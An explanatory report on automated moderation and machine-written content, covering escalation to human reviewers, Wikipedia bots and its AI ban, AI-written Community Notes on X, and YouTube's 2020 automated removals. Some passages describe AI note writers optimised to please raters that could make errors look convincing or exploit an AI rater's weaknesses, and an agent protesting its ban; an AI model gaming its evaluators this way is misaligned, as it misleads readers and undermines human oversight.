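| Method | Cases sent to people | Errors caught | Errors left | Total cost, in errors |
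|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always trust the model | 0 | 0 | 150 | 150 |
| Threshold on the model's confidence | 331 | 117 | 33 | 245 |
| Learned escalation | 148 | 105 | 45 | 140 |

Learned escalation caught nearly as many errors as the confidence threshold with less than half the reviews. But it was only 7 percent cheaper than never asking anyone, and the confidence threshold cost much more than never asking. If a review cost a tenth as much as an error, the totals would be 150 for never asking, 66 for the confidence threshold and 60 for learned escalation. Both kinds of escalation would then clearly be worth using, and the choice between them would matter much less.

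Bachar and colleagues report a larger saving of 71 percent, from $132 with the confidence threshold to $38 with learned escalation. But their formula counts each caught error twice, first by leaving its cost out of the total and then by subtracting it. Counting each error once reduces the saving to 43 percent.

The advantage was less consistent on a set of 1,500 short videos in 12 languages. Learned escalation reduced costs for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o but made no difference for two versions of the open model Qwen3. The method also needs labelled cases from the site that uses it, around 3,500 for the texts and 800 for the videos. Asking the models to reason step by step didn't help, because it raised their confidence without making it more accurate.

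The two inconclusive answers can also determine who handles a case. If the evidence is inconclusive, perhaps because a video has no transcript, Bachar and colleagues suggest sending the case to a senior reviewer. If the definition is inconclusive, the case should go to the people who maintain the guidelines, because the rule may have a gap. An ordinary confidence threshold would put both cases in the same queue, where a reviewer might keep deciding individual posts without anyone fixing the rule.

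## Whether bots can originate content or only improve it

ClueBot NG and TikTok's labelling system judge material that people have already made. A site that wanted to do without people altogether would also need programs to write the material. The objection that bots can't originate content combines four claims:

- Bots only rearrange what people have already recorded.
- Bots can't witness events or interview anyone.
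- Bots can't judge what is worth saying.
- Bots can't answer for what they publish.

A program could fail one of these tests and pass the others, just as a ghostwriter can write an original speech that a politician is then held responsible for.

### Articles made from databases

Wikipedia's first bot, Rambot, generated new articles from US government data. Starting in October 2002, it put details such as location and population into a simple template for towns that had no article yet. According to reframe[Tech], a German technology policy project, Rambot created over 30,000 articles when the English Wikipedia had only 50,000. The sudden growth was controversial. People still argue about whether bots should create articles in bulk, even when the facts are right, as Tetteroo (2024) points out in *Autonomous Agents and Cultures of Participation*.

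Lsjbot worked on a much larger scale. Sverker Johansson, an editor of the Swedish Wikipedia, wrote it to create short articles about species and places. It used no language model. In June 2013 it produced the site's millionth article, and by then it had created almost half of the site's articles. By January 2019 it had made 9.5 million articles, about a third in Swedish and two thirds in Cebuano, a language of the Philippines. Johansson explained that Lsjbot no longer creates articles in Swedish because "opinions shifted" among the editors there.

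Is an article like this original? Suppose a census lists a town with 4,200 people and an area of 12 square kilometres. A bot could write three kinds of sentence about it:

- "The town has 4,200 inhabitants" repeats the record.
- "It has 350 inhabitants per square kilometre" may not be in the record, but anyone could work it out.
- "It is the only town in the county that has grown in every census since 1900" takes a comparison of many records, and perhaps nobody had made it before.

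All three sentences follow from the data, but the third could be news even to the people who collected it.

Rambot didn't originate content, if originating means adding information or judgement that the recorded material lacked. Its pages were new, but their information came from the census, and the person who wrote the template judged which figures readers would want. This was a limit of Rambot's design. A program that searched the same records for surprising comparisons would come closer to originating content.

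More recent systems also rely heavily on existing text. Reeves and Simperl reviewed 51 studies of automated writing for Wikipedia, and the most common input was Wikipedia itself. That makes sense for a summary or a list of links, but some systems used existing articles to write supposedly new ones, although Wikipedia doesn't accept its own articles as sources. Others used web searches, sometimes only 20 results, or Wikidata, a database of linked facts where only about a tenth of entries cite an outside source. None of the systems produced everything a full article can contain.

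These studies are weak evidence that bots can only rearrange existing content, because researchers designed most of the systems to do just that. The usual tests also couldn't have detected an original contribution. Forty-four of the studies used automatic measures, which mostly score how closely the output resembles existing text. If the reference sentence is "The bridge opened in 1949 and carries two lanes of traffic," a program that changes the year to 1994 still matches 10 of the 11 words. Correctly adding why the town needed a bridge would not raise the score.

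Only four studies asked experienced Wikipedia editors for their opinion. Seven put generated text on Wikipedia and watched what happened to it. This is more realistic, but the results are hard to interpret because editors may delete a text for copying its source too closely, and a text that nobody changes may have had no readers.

### New proofs and a disputed enzyme

Machines can sometimes do more than rearrange what people have recorded. In November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that multiplying two very large n-by-n matrices (grids of numbers) takes about n^2.25 arithmetic steps and no fewer. Many researchers had expected about n^2, according to Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026). Because the result contradicts that expectation, the system is unlikely to have only repeated what experts had written.

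That result was one of many. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), an analysis on the forum LessWrong, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results of the past decade, so AI does not mainly search for counterexamples.

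Whether anyone knew a result before is a more useful test of originality than whether it was already implied by the axioms. Every theorem follows from the axioms, so by the second test no human mathematician has originated anything either.

Discoveries about the physical world are less clear-cut than proofs. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 agents running its model Claude had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists use to edit genes.

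Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called Anthropic's CRISPR-like discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. CNN reported the dispute in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026). Mestre didn't allege deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic told The New York Times that it hadn't trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team couldn't read them.

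The DNA sequences were already in the databases, so the contribution was to notice that some of them form a system like CRISPR. There are at least three accounts of who did that:

- The agents noticed it independently. The Copenhagen team would still have been first, but rival human teams often make the same discovery separately.
- People at Anthropic pointed the agents in the right direction, so part of the judgement was theirs.
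- The unpublished work somehow influenced the model, in which case the agents repeated a discovery that people had already made.

Anthropic's statement is evidence against the third account but doesn't help much in deciding between the other two. To do that, an outsider would need to see the instructions the agents received and every point at which a person stepped in, because a finished discovery, like a finished article, doesn't show how much of the thinking a person did.

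### First-hand information

The claim about witnessing is true in a narrower form. A program that can use only recorded material can't find out what nobody has recorded. Neither can a journalist who never leaves the desk, so the obstacle is a lack of access, not of intelligence.

Instruments give programs some access to events. The seismometers behind Quakebot's stories, for example, can register an earthquake before any reporter hears of it. But instruments measure only what they are built to measure. When Quakebot falsely reported an earthquake in Santa Barbara, anyone there could have told the Los Angeles Times that they felt no shaking.

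A chatbot can ask questions and record the answers, so "can't interview" is too strong if interviewing means only that. It is much harder for a program to go to a flooded house, notice something nobody thought to ask about, or persuade a frightened official to talk. Reporters who do these things create the records that later summaries depend on. Science also depends on new observations. As of early October, nobody knew what the disputed enzyme system does, and finding out will probably take laboratory experiments as well as more database searches.

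Wikipedia is a poor place to test whether bots can originate content, because its rule against original research also stops human editors from publishing first-hand reports. Its co-founder Jimmy Wales sees a more modest use for AI agents, which could alert editors to niche news that the community would otherwise miss, according to The Straits Times' *Wikipedia won’t let AI edit articles, cofounder says*. These alerts would still depend on someone having reported the news first.

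### Choosing a subject and answering for it

In early March 2026, an AI agent called Tom wrote several Wikipedia articles under the name TomWikiAssist. According to Phonandroid's *Cette IA s'est-elle vraiment rebellée contre Wikipédia*, its operator, Bryan Jacobs, had asked it to write articles it would find interesting. Editors soon identified it as an AI and banned it. The agent then complained on its blog, in a post that 404 Media quoted in *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles*: "I wrote those articles. Long Bets, Constitutional AI, Scalable Oversight. I chose them."

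That was true in the ordinary sense that Jacobs set the task and the agent picked the subjects. Two of the three subjects it named are methods from AI safety research, a narrow range for an encyclopedia. The protest was less spontaneous than it looked, because Jacobs had suggested that the agent defend itself on its blog.

Programs can pick subjects, and there is some evidence that they can do it usefully. Wiki Education, an organisation that trains students and other newcomers to edit Wikipedia, asked students in seven classes to fill in a survey whenever they used AI for their assignments. *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* reports that students called the AI helpful in 87 percent of 102 responses, and found it very useful for choosing articles to work on and spotting missing sections. These were the students' own impressions, and nobody checked how many of the gaps were worth filling.

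People's choices of subject are not neutral either. Johansson defended Lsjbot by arguing that without it, articles are "mainly written by young, white, male nerds and reflect male interests". But a bot that works from a database reflects the interests of whoever compiled the database, and language models may have a similar problem. Yasseri warns in *Wikipedia at the Crossroads* that models trained on dominant narratives may marginalise minority views.

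Whether something is "worth saying" also depends on the community. In one study in Reeves and Simperl's review, crowd workers and experienced Wikipedia editors both rated a program's suggestions for new sections. Their ratings differed significantly because the editors also applied their own views of what makes a section suitable. A program can learn to predict those views, but its predictions don't settle disagreements among the editors.

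Tom also complained that editors hardly discussed the edits and instead asked who was running it. Their questions were reasonable if they wanted someone who could be held responsible for the articles. A program can explain or correct an edit, but banning the program does little to deter an operator who can start another.

People can take responsibility for a program's text, but some are unwilling to. At a meeting of Wikipedia volunteers in July 2026, Netha Hussain described a tool that replaces outdated archive links. She had used AI to write the code, but the tool follows fixed rules, according to Diff's *Notes from the Wiki AI Pre-Conference* (2026). She keeps language models out of her tools because she feels accountable for what they produce. That accountability is a good reason to limit what a program publishes, but it doesn't affect whether the program's text is original.

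### Why English Wikipedia banned machine-written text

English Wikipedia banned AI writing because its editors were worried about models adding too much, not because they had decided that machines can't originate content.

Wikipedia's November 2025 guideline was only that editors should not use language models to create new articles from scratch (quoted in Willison, 2025). On March 20, 2026, editors accepted a broader rule that forbids using language models to generate or rewrite article content (404 Media, *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*). The vote was 40 to 2, according to Information Age. The stated reason is that such text "often violates several of Wikipedia's core content policies", which require neutral writing and verifiable sources and forbid original research.

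Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) reproduces the two exceptions:

1. Editors may use a model to suggest basic copyedits to their own writing. They must review the suggestions, and the model must not add content of its own.
2. Editors may use a model to translate an article from another language's Wikipedia, if they follow separate guidance on translation.

The first exception in Wikipedia's guideline *Writing articles with large language models* allows "basic copyedits". An earlier copy allowed "refinements", so editors seem to have narrowed the exception within days. The guideline warns that a model can go beyond what an editor asked for and change the text's meaning so that the sources no longer support it.

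Wikipedia's ban on bot-written content is not evidence that bots can only rearrange existing material. The site also asks its human editors to arrange what others have published, and it counts any claim that no source supports as original research, whoever writes it. A bot that reliably only rearranged published material would therefore suit an encyclopedia well.

Workload mattered as much as principle. Lebleu, the editor who proposed the rule, was concerned about AI agents as well as people with chatbots. "An AI agent can just run wild 24 hours per day," Lebleu told Adair (2026) in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*. Diff reports one volunteer's finding that about every thirty minutes, a new editor attempts an AI-written edit. About 55 percent of the flags raised by the volunteer's detection program are false alarms, so someone has to check each one.

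Some editors also value human authorship for its own sake. Barkeep49, an influential editor, told Adair that it is important to Wikipedians "that our content be written by humans". Better models could resolve the objection about sources and might reduce the workload, but they would not change this preference for human authors.

The ban passed by a large majority, but only 42 people voted, on a site that millions read. Opposition was considerably stronger at the German Wikipedia, which had adopted a similar ban in February with a majority of almost two thirds, according to heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*.

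The translation exception could let in the errors that the ban is meant to keep out. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding Hallucinations to Wikipedia Articles* describes how an organisation called OKA paid contractors to translate articles by pasting them into chatbots. According to the German report, translators must know the other language well enough to verify the translation, and must also check the original article's sources. A contractor who works quickly has little incentive to check either the translation or the sources.

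### How accurate machine-written articles are

The best argument for machine-written articles is coverage, because many subjects have no article in most languages and volunteers will never write them all. Reeves and Simperl note that more than half of the articles in the Serbo-Croatian and Vietnamese Wikipedias are automatically generated. A template that copies numbers from a census is also about as accurate as the census, but no more accurate.

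Reeves and Simperl also warn that in a small language with few editors, large numbers of automatic articles could take away the creative work that attracts people and leave them little say over which subjects their encyclopedia covers. One user has generated over a million articles of disputed quality in the Egyptian Arabic Wikipedia.

Language models can write about far more subjects than a template can, but they are harder to trust. Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, flagged 178 of 3,078 new articles by Wiki Education's participants. Staff then spent a month in the summer of 2025 comparing the flagged articles with their sources. More than two thirds contained claims that the cited source didn't support, and in most of the flagged articles this was true of nearly every cited sentence. Only 7 percent contained invented references, which staff had expected to find.

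That comes to about 12 articles with fake sources and around 120 with real sources that didn't support the text. A program that only checks whether a reference exists would miss most of the bad articles. A reader couldn't have confirmed the claims from the footnotes, though the claims weren't necessarily false.

This is strong evidence against pasting chatbot text into an encyclopedia, but weaker evidence about what models can do. The writers were mostly newcomers, the models date from 2025 or earlier, and the detector may have missed drafts that people checked and rewrote. Wiki Education also didn't review the unflagged articles the same way, so there is no human failure rate for comparison.

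Newer models have fixed part of the problem. In an interview summarised by International Business Times UK's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI*, Lebleu said invented references are now much rarer, but citations that don't support the text are still "extremely commonplace". Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026) also found that chatbots' claims often weren't in the cited source.

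When text is flagged, Wiki Education staff remove it and ask the contributor to quote the passage that supports each claim. If the contributor can do so, the text may go back, which makes this policy more permissive than an outright ban. It tests for the fault the reviewers found, and would also catch a person who cites carelessly. But it takes a lot of work for each article, which is hard to ask of volunteers who already have too many to check.

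Grokipedia, which Elon Musk launched in October 2025 as a rival to Wikipedia, is the largest experiment in doing without human writers. Its articles come from Grok, a language model made by Musk's company xAI. It is an imperfect test of whether bots can originate content, because much of its initial material came from Wikipedia. *What did Elon change?* (2025) cites a report headlined "Grokipedia Applies a Right-Wing Filter to Wikipedia". If the headline is fair, the model added a political slant, which counts as judgement even if it makes an encyclopedia worse.

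Measuring Grokipedia's overlap with Wikipedia or its political slant doesn't give its error rate. *Can we cite Wikipedia?* (2025) recounts a rough estimate for human-written encyclopedias, a 2005 comparison in *Nature* that found an average of about four errors per science article in Wikipedia and three in Encyclopaedia Britannica. A fair test would give experts matching Grokipedia and Wikipedia articles without telling them which was which. They would need to count errors per claim as well as per article, because longer articles have more room for mistakes. They would also need to check separately whether each cited source supports the text.

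## Machine writing with human approval on X

Grokipedia has no human writers. On X, Musk's social network, AI programs write Community Notes, but people still decide which ones readers see. The notes mostly compile what others have published, so they are weak evidence about whether bots can produce original content but much better evidence about how well human approval works when machines do most of the writing.

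### How a note reaches readers

To take part in Community Notes, people must have been active on X for at least six months and have a verified phone number and a clean record, according to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025). They must cite a source in each note, and they rate one another's notes helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. In practice, a note needs at least ten ratings to reach Helpful status, which makes it visible to everyone.

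With a majority vote, the larger political camp could decide what everyone sees. X instead uses a bridging algorithm, which looks for agreement between people who usually disagree. It counts the three ratings as 1, 0.5 and 0. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, give the formula that predicts each rating:

r = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u·f_n

- r is the rating that user u is expected to give note n.
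- μ is how favourably raters in general rate notes.
- i_u is how much more or less generous this user is than others.
- f_u is the user's viewpoint and f_n is the note's slant. Their product is positive when the two match and negative when they clash.
- i_n is what remains, the note's appeal once generosity and viewpoint are accounted for. The algorithm uses it as the note's helpfulness score.

The algorithm estimates all the terms together, choosing values that bring the predictions close to the real ratings. It uses no data on how raters vote in elections, but on X a negative f_u usually corresponds to a left-leaning rater and a positive one to a right-leaning rater.

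In an invented example with μ = 0.5, ten equally generous people (i_u = 0) rate two notes. Eight lean left (f_u = −1) and two lean right (f_u = 1).

| | Left-leaning raters' average | Right-leaning raters' average | Average of all ten | Slant (f_n) | Helpfulness score (i_n) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.80 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Note B | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 |

For note A, the formula predicts a rating of 0.5 + (−1)(−0.5) = 1 from the left and 0.5 + (1)(−0.5) = 0 from the right. The slant explains every rating, so the note gets no credit for helpfulness. Note B has a lower average rating but scores higher because both sides like it.

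The formula doesn't measure whether a note is true, so an accurate correction that one side dislikes looks just like note A. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* describes the spread of a false story that the politician James Talarico had been hospitalised in a mental institution. Contributors proposed more than a hundred notes on the most prominent posts, but only about 2 percent had become Helpful when DiResta checked.

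This probably also explains much of why NewsGuard found so few notes on false election posts in October 2026. AI programs were writing more than half of all helpful notes by then, so a shortage of writers is unlikely to be the main reason.

### Letting AI propose notes

In July 2025, X announced that anyone could build an AI note writer and insisted that humans were "still in charge", according to MediaPost's *AI Chatbots To Begin Writing 'Community Notes' On X*. X admitted the first AI writer to the program on September 2. According to Li and colleagues, the reasoning was that people trust Community Notes because of who rates the notes, regardless of who writes them, so AI could help with the writing as long as only people did the rating. Raters can see which notes are AI-generated.

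An AI writer can choose only from feeds of posts that X supplies. These are posts on which users have requested a note, or under which they have asked something like "@grok is this true?" The smallest feed contains the roughly 430 posts a day with the strongest demand for a note. The largest has about 24,000 a day and is open only to writers with a good record.

A new AI writer first has to pass three automatic checks on its 50 most recent trial notes, which Miller and colleagues describe:

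- At least 95 percent must have working links.
- A classifier must find at least 98 percent free of harassment and abuse.
- A model called ClaimOpinion predicts whether people will find each note helpful, based on whether it addresses the post's claim without adding opinion. At least 30 percent of the notes must score above the weakest fifth of past Helpful notes, and no more than 30 percent may score below the weakest twentieth.

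None of these checks tests whether a note is true. They also turned away few applicants. Of the 65 accounts that began the trial, 32 published notes for rating and only five failed the ClaimOpinion check. The others either didn't finish the trial or passed it but published nothing.

After that, a writer's daily quota depends on its hit rate. This is the number of its notes that became Helpful, minus the number that became Not Helpful, divided by all its notes:

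| Hit rate | Notes allowed per day |
|---|---|
| 2% | 6 |
| 5% | 15 |
| 10% | 50 |
| 15% | 200 |
| 20% or more | 500 |

A writer with 14 Helpful and 2 Not Helpful notes out of 100 has a hit rate of 12 percent and can propose 110 notes a day. X limits how fast this daily quota can grow and cuts it to five or fewer if raters reject most of the writer's latest notes.

The quota discourages spam, but it also rewards writers for avoiding contested subjects. DiResta's election bot began writing about health to raise its numbers. Its notes on harmless topics such as the causes of body odour did well, while notes on the safety of COVID vaccines got a very hostile reception.

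### X's own writer

The largest AI writer belongs to X itself. The Community Writer, as X calls it, uses several accounts and works as follows:

1. A model predicts from a post's content and popularity whether it will get a Helpful note, and drops unpromising posts.
2. Two versions of Grok research the post, and each either writes up to three drafts or declines. X trained one of them specifically on what raters had found helpful in the past.
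3. Filters discard weak drafts. One predicts the raters' verdict, another compares the draft with recent successes and failures, and a third checks screenshots of the sources against any images or video in the post.
4. After submission, another model looks at the incoming ratings every minute and deletes notes that are likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings.

In June 2026 the Community Writer produced about 240,000 drafts. Filters removed about five in six before any person saw them, and the Community Writer submitted the remaining 40,000 or so as notes. About 3,600 of these, or one in eleven, won people's approval and became Helpful.

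Miller and colleagues report that the Community Writer wrote 41 percent of all proposed notes that month and 52 percent of the Helpful ones, but used only 22 percent of the ratings. It produced nearly four times as many Helpful notes per rating as all other writers combined. This is partly because it writes well, but it also picks posts where a note is likely to succeed and withdraws failing notes before they use up more ratings, which human writers seldom do as quickly.

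In the same paper, 42 percent of posts with a Helpful note had proposed notes only from AI and 30 percent only from people, which leaves 28 percent with both. Miller and colleagues take the 42 percent as a sign that people felt no need to propose an alternative. But people would have written notes on some of those posts if AI hadn't done so first, so AI added coverage for at most 42 percent of the posts with a Helpful note.

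All six people who wrote that paper work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, so they were assessing their own product. Three of them, Brad Miller, Jay Baxter and Keith Coleman, also co-wrote the 2025 design paper with Haiwen Li and Michiel Bakker of MIT. Li and Bakker later ran a separate evaluation and thanked the same three for discussions. But X publishes its notes and ratings, so outsiders can check many of the numbers.

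### AI and human notes on the same posts

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, built an AI writer and ran it on X from November 2025 to January 2026. Grok searched for evidence, and GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, decided whether a post needed a note and, if so, wrote it. Li and Bakker compared the program's 1,614 published notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people.

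A smaller share of the AI notes than of the human notes reached Helpful status (13.07 percent compared with 18.02 percent). But among people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes had a higher average helpfulness score (0.21 compared with 0.18). The difference in timing explains most of this apparent contradiction.

The AI writer had to wait until enough users had flagged a post, while people could write as soon as they saw it. On posts with both kinds of note, 66 percent of the human notes came first. Earlier notes are visible for longer and in a better position, so they collect more ratings. Human notes received a median of 51 ratings, and AI notes received 22.

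The algorithm is cautious about notes with few ratings and pulls their scores towards zero. In simplified form, if people rate a note d higher than the other terms predict, its score after n ratings is

i_n = d · n / (n + λ)

where λ sets the strength of the pull. Take invented values of d = 0.45 and λ = 5, and suppose a note needs a score of 0.40 to become Helpful. With 51 ratings the note scores 0.41 and readers see it. With 22 ratings the same note scores 0.37 and they don't.

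When Li and Bakker used only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, each note on that post had the same number of ratings, so the pull affected them equally and the AI notes' small advantage became visible. Both averages were low because this restriction left only about eight ratings per note.

Other comparisons support this explanation. The gap in Helpful status mostly disappears when the notes have had similar exposure:

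| Notes compared | AI notes that became Helpful | Human notes that became Helpful |
|---|---|---|
| All | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| At least 10 ratings | 18.7% | 20.9% |
| At least 30 ratings | 27.9% | 27.0% |
| Written within 60 minutes of each other | 21.6% | 22.8% |
| Written within 30 minutes of each other | 21.6% | 20.7% |

The last two rows cover only 12 and 6 percent of the AI notes, so they can't rule out a moderate difference either way. They suggest that the AI writer would have done about as well as people if it had started at the same time. Raters who saw both kinds of note on a post rated them the same in 71 percent of comparisons, preferred the AI note in 15.8 percent, and preferred the human note in 13.2 percent.

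Raters across the political spectrum found the AI notes helpful more often than the human notes, though the gap was smaller on the right. Among right-leaning raters, an average of 73 percent found an AI note helpful, compared with 67 percent for a human note. Among neutral raters, the figures were 90 and 77 percent. Raters also praised the AI notes' sources more often and were less likely to call the notes biased.

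They also complained more often that an AI note wasn't needed. On the same posts, 36.6 percent of critical ratings of AI notes made this complaint, compared with 25.7 percent for human notes. The program often treated jokes, satire or personal opinions as factual claims and corrected them, so even an accurate note could be unnecessary.

R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026) covered all notes from September 2025 to March 2026 and found that 18.0 percent of AI notes became Helpful, about twice the human rate of 8.9 percent. Much of this gap may come from the choice of posts, because the study compared notes on different posts. AI writers get posts on which users already want a note, and any note probably has a better chance there. On the posts in Li and Bakker's study, 18 percent of human notes also became Helpful.

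### Eight accounts, then one company

AI accounts quickly took over much of the note writing. *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes* (Mantzarlis, 2025) reported that by November 2025 an AI account was already the most prolific contributor, with 1,143 notes in under three months. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI accounts wrote 50.3 percent of all visible notes, according to Indicator, a publication on digital deception. Indicator argued that power had passed to "a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers".

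After X published its paper and code, DiResta and two Indicator journalists reported in *Briefing* (2026) that six accounts running X's Community Writer had produced more than 90 percent of AI notes in September and 55 percent of all Helpful notes. X had set up Community Notes so that the company would no longer decide what counted as misinformation, and the three writers argue that it has now taken back much of that power.

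In 2024, before AI arrived, the top 1 percent of authors already wrote almost a third of Helpful notes, according to Indicator's *Community fact-checking on X survived Elon Musk. It may not survive AI*. But those authors were separate people who could notice different things, while six accounts that run the same program are likely to miss the same things.

X says its writer uses the same public interface and follows the same quotas as everyone else's. Even so, X can have an advantage, because notes often cite other posts on X, and outsiders have to pay for Grok or for access to those posts, while X's engineers don't. Few unpaid developers could afford to generate 240,000 drafts in a month. X's notes don't seem unusually good. Counting deleted notes, about 9 percent become Helpful, which is similar to the rate for other leading bots.

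Human approval limits this power but doesn't remove it. Raters can reject a note that X's program wrote, but they have nothing to approve on a post until someone writes a note, so human writers are still needed. In June, even the largest feed left out about 27 percent of the posts on which people had written Helpful notes, so no AI writer that relied on the feeds could have covered those posts.

X's control of the main writer is also awkward because Musk spreads some of the rumours. NewsGuard found four false midterm claims on Musk's account, none with a note, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims* (2026). Most of the false election posts in the sample had no note either, so this isn't evidence that the Community Writer skips Musk's posts in particular, but it is a good reason for outsiders to keep checking which posts the program covers.

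### The risks the designers named

In 2025, Li and colleagues warned of four dangers: persuasive but false notes, overloaded raters, discouraged human writers and a uniform, bland style. The evidence is weakest for the most serious of these.

An AI writer that learns to please raters could become good at making errors look convincing, and X has trained one of its models on raters' judgments. In Li and Bakker's study, critical raters marked AI notes as incorrect about as often as human ones (24.0 and 22.6 percent). This is only mildly reassuring, because ratings are a poor way to find errors that raters don't notice. A 2024 study cited by Miller and colleagues found that 97 percent of the notes it examined on COVID vaccines were entirely accurate, but it predates AI writers. Neither X's evaluation nor Li and Bakker's had experts check whether the AI notes were true.

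A false note can also do harm even if raters never approve it. In October 2025, an MSNBC clip showed large crowds at a protest in Boston, and a proposed note wrongly claimed the video was from 2017. Raters did not approve this one. But contributors can see proposed notes, screenshots of it spread, and Senator Ted Cruz relied on it in a since-deleted tweet, according to CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025).

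AI-written notes have overloaded raters less than they might have. About 88 percent of notes lack enough ratings to get a verdict, but that share has been fairly stable for three years, so AI didn't create the problem. X's filters and deletions clearly save ratings. Miller and colleagues also suggest that volunteers may stay longer if more of the notes they rate succeed, but don't test this.

**Discouraged writers.** A rough calculation from published figures suggests that human output of Helpful notes fell by about a sixth or more after AI writers arrived, although AI added far more notes than were lost. Helpful notes per day rose by 86 percent between the start of September 2025, just before the first AI writer, and September 2026, so there were 186 for every 100 before. If X's accounts wrote 55 percent of those 186, people wrote at most 84.

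AI may not have caused the fall. The number of active authors was already declining for most of 2025, and only 29 percent of those who started writing in early 2023 were still active two years later, as Indicator reported. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) left open how AI affects participation. X could test this by hiding AI notes from a random group of contributors for a few months and seeing whether they write more.

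X is also testing collaborative notes, in which a user requests a note, AI drafts it, and volunteer contributors improve it through ratings and suggestions, according to Social Media Today's *X Tests Collaborative AI-Powered Community Notes*. Improving a draft takes less effort than writing a note, but contributors start from the AI's view of what is wrong with the post.

**Uniform style.** Li and Bakker's program wrote longer notes than people did, used more difficult language, and cited Reuters in 7.7 percent of its notes, compared with 1.6 percent of human notes. These differences show that the AI had a recognisable style, but not that AI notes are becoming more alike. X's design does encourage similarity, because one of its filters rejects drafts that resemble recent failures and the model trained on past ratings learns what raters already like.

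### If AI also did the rating

X already discards drafts and deletes notes using models that predict ratings. Letting such a model approve notes would be a small technical step, most of which Li and colleagues outline. A model would predict how users with different viewpoints would rate a note, and the system would calculate i_n from those predicted ratings. They propose this for training AI writers and want people to keep deciding which notes are published.

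A model could rate every note within minutes. In R Street Institute's data, most notes never got a verdict, and the median wait for those that did was about six hours. The professional fact-checkers interviewed for *Fact-checking at a crossroads* (2026) also named slow publishing as a weakness of community-based checking.

Simulating raters would do little for contested subjects, though. An accurate simulation would reproduce the raters' disagreements, and a true note that one side dislikes would still score near zero. For more election corrections to be published, the AI rater would have to judge whether notes are accurate instead of predicting whether people will agree. That might well inform readers better. But X would then be publishing its own fact-checks, and people who distrust the company would have little reason to accept them.

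Mistakes would also be harder to catch. If the writer and the rater learned from the same past ratings, they would tend to miss the same errors, and the writer could learn to exploit the rater's weaknesses. Human raters sometimes know things neither model can look up. For example, someone who had been at the Boston protest would have known at once that the note about 2017 was wrong.

The models would also lose their source of correction. X trains its writer, filters and deletion model on human ratings. Without new ratings, X couldn't tell whether the simulated raters still resembled human raters, especially on newly controversial subjects.

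AI could help raters without replacing them. Li and colleagues suggest having one AI argue against a note and another defend it, so that the rater judges an argument instead of researching the claim from scratch. The R Street Institute study estimates that steering raters towards writers whose notes usually succeed could nearly double the number of corrections readers see. But this steering would probably help X's own program most and specialists in contested subjects least.

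X could safely test an AI rater by having it rate every note without counting its ratings, then comparing them with the human ratings. Experts would still have to check some of the notes that both the AI and the humans approved, since both could be wrong.

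## What happens when reviewers are withdrawn

X has kept its human raters, but other platforms have tried to operate with far fewer people. YouTube and Facebook did so in an emergency in 2020, and Meta, Facebook's owner, has been doing so by choice in 2026.

### When moderators went home

In March 2020, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, both companies sent reviewers home and relied more on software.

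YouTube normally uses software to find suspicious videos and people to judge them. Every quarter, its reviewers decide that millions of flagged videos can stay up, according to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020). With few reviewers available, the company let the software remove videos by itself, knowing that some of them would be acceptable. The alternative was to remove only what the remaining staff had time to check, which would have kept removals accurate but left more harmful videos up. YouTube accepted especially low accuracy for violent extremism and child safety, where removals more than tripled.

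The first two rows below come from Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter* (2020). The third comes from Google (2022) and covers a period when people again reviewed most kinds of flagged video before YouTube acted. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

| Quarter | Videos removed | Appeals | Videos reinstated | Appeals that succeeded | Reinstated per 1,000 removed |
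|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to March 2020 | 6.1 million | 166,000 | 41,000 | 25% | 7 |
| April to June 2020 | 11.4 million | 325,000 | 161,000 | 50% | 14 |
| July to September 2022 | 5.6 million | 271,000 | 29,000 | 11% | 5 |

Half of the appeals succeeded in the second quarter of 2020, but the error rate among all removals may have been different. Fewer than 3 percent of removals led to an appeal, and people are probably more likely to appeal when they have a good case. The 161,000 reinstated videos are closer to a minimum for the number wrongly removed. YouTube had also given people less reason to appeal, because it mostly stopped issuing strikes (penalties against a channel) for videos that no person had reviewed. Some of these appeals concern videos removed in the previous quarter, since creators have 30 days to appeal, according to Google's *Transparency Report*.

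By September, YouTube was bringing reviewers back. Its chief product officer, Neal Mohan, told the Financial Times that machines "couldn't be as precise as humans" and that people were needed for more nuanced decisions about hate speech, medical misinformation and harassment (Tubefilter, 2020). In the same newspaper, Claire Wardle of First Draft, a non-profit that worked on misinformation, said that AI had become good at spotting violent or sexual images but would have trouble assessing a rambling three-hour conspiracy video, which even people might find hard to judge (Taiwan FactCheck Center, *AI執法過當 YouTube擬重增人工審查比重*, 2020).

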